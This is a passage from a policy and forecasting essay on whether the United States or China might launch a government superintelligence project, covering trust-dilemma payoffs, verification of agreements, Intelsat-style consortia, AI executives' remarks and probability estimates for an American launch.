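A supporter could reject the first assumption. Someone who wants a project to prevent theft or share the profits doesn't need to believe that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, a rival has less reason to attack, which reduces the first danger. But there is also less need to hurry, so this reply supports a slow, careful project rather than a race.

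The second assumption may also be wrong. Chinese leaders may not yet believe that superintelligence is near or decisive, and if they don't, they wouldn't attack an American project in its early years. Katzke and Futerman answer that the United States would then have no race to win. A supporter of the project might still want a head start in case Chinese leaders changed their minds, but a visible project is one of the things most likely to persuade them.

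The most practical reply is that private companies are already trying to build superintelligence. Harris and Harris think China would probably try to sabotage a private developer that came close, just as it would a government project. On this view, the work will be dangerous either way, and Washington can only choose whether to put it under state control. Katzke and Futerman would prefer an international agreement that stopped both government and private projects.

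Whether such an agreement could work depends on how much trust it needs. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the probability *p* that the rival will also hold back satisfies

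10 × p > 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 11%

If those numbers were right, even poor inspections would be enough. But the result depends heavily on the payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier to compare national projects, and an accident risk of 5% for one project and 8% for two, a state would have to be at least 67% sure of its rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The result of any such model depends on how much each government fears losing.

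Katzke and Futerman disagree most with Harris and Harris about whether governments could verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI by its enormous data centres. They admit this would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed fewer chips. Their claim is already doubtful, because such data centres also serve ordinary customers. Harris and Harris say that no national-security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They would accept only controls that work without trust, such as chips that report how their owners use them, and they expect those to take years.

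### Several governments instead of one

The leaders of the two best-known AI start-ups have shown some interest in public control. In March 2026 Sam Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, though he thought such a project unlikely on the current course.

Dario Amodei was more guarded when a CBS interviewer asked him in September whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", the newsletter Obsolete reports. He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He then backed away from handing anything over and spoke of joint oversight by elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange.

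Obsolete points out that Amodei has also said powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, long before any such arrangement. It adds that a democratic process would start with whether to build AGI at all. This is also a problem for supporters of a government project because, if September's poll is a guide, a project that truly answered to the public might have to stop.

Both executives would lose a great deal if a government took over their companies, and neither has offered to transfer control. Their remarks suggest they might cooperate with a government project if the terms were good, which matters because the project would most likely take the form of a consortium or a voluntary contract.

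Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether several governments could build AGI together. It compares a project led by the United Nations with one run by a coalition of countries, a single government or private companies. It also considers a project modeled on Intelsat, which the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members voted according to how much they had invested, and the American member began with 61%. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English and tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable.

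The Intelsat model would appeal to Washington because the United States could keep a majority while allies gained some power to check the president. It would do less to end the race with China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a competing organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. An AGI coalition without China might provoke the same response as a purely American project, or a stronger one if it pooled the allies' chips and chipmaking machines.

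### If the government is China's

Some of these arguments change if the Chinese government runs the project. The Communist Party already has great power over Chinese companies, so a merger would concentrate power less than it would in the United States. Foreigners might lose more than Chinese citizens would, because Chinese developers now publish many of their best models and a national project would probably keep them secret.

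Public accountability is a much weaker argument in China, because voters can't remove the leadership. Harris and Harris expect a superintelligence under the party's control to serve Xi Jinping personally. That could make a project dangerous even for senior officials, because Xi might no longer need them once machines could do their work. Xi also has reason to be wary, since the scientists and security officers who ran the system could turn it against him. An autocrat who recognized that risk might keep several developers competing, or tightly control a single project.

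Beijing could copy some of the safety features Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, such as automatic reports when a training run passes a certain size. It would struggle to copy the ones that depend on people challenging their superiors. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, after he warned colleagues about the virus that causes Covid. An engineer who noticed an alarming result in a secret national project would have even more reason to keep quiet. But Xi could order a pause without worrying about shareholders, courts or an election.

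The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* also applies less strongly to Beijing. Chinese leaders would share the fear of war and of losing control of AI, but they have no liberal democracy to protect. An agreement would therefore have to be based on the two dangers both governments recognize.

### The effect on the odds

Arguments over whether a project is wise affect the forecast only if they persuade the people who could start one. Fear of theft is the most likely to persuade them, because it matters to both American parties and to the security agencies. The objection that a project would concentrate power will probably persuade Trump's opponents more than his officials. Democrats are about to control both chambers of Congress, and they have little reason to give his administration tens of billions of dollars and sole command of AGI. This makes an American launch less likely before January 2029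 and puts more of the probability in the three years after.

The idea of public ownership has become more popular on the left, but its supporters can get most of what they want through taxes or shares. This growing support raises the chance of a takeover that would count under Carlini's test more than it raises the chance of a project in the strict sense.

Safety rules would mostly affect what happens after a launch. If strict pauses cut a launched American project's chance of building AIR-10 first from 50% to 40%, the chance that the US launches a project by the end of 2031 and that project finishes first would fall from 10% to 8%. The chance of a launch could stay the same, or rise slightly if the rules reassured Congress.

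These considerations are too weak and mixed to move the 20% estimate for an American launch. A proven theft of frontier weights would raise it, especially if the company had followed the National Security Agency's guidance. Officials could no longer assume that better rules would protect private developers, and the strongest practical objection to a single project would be gone.
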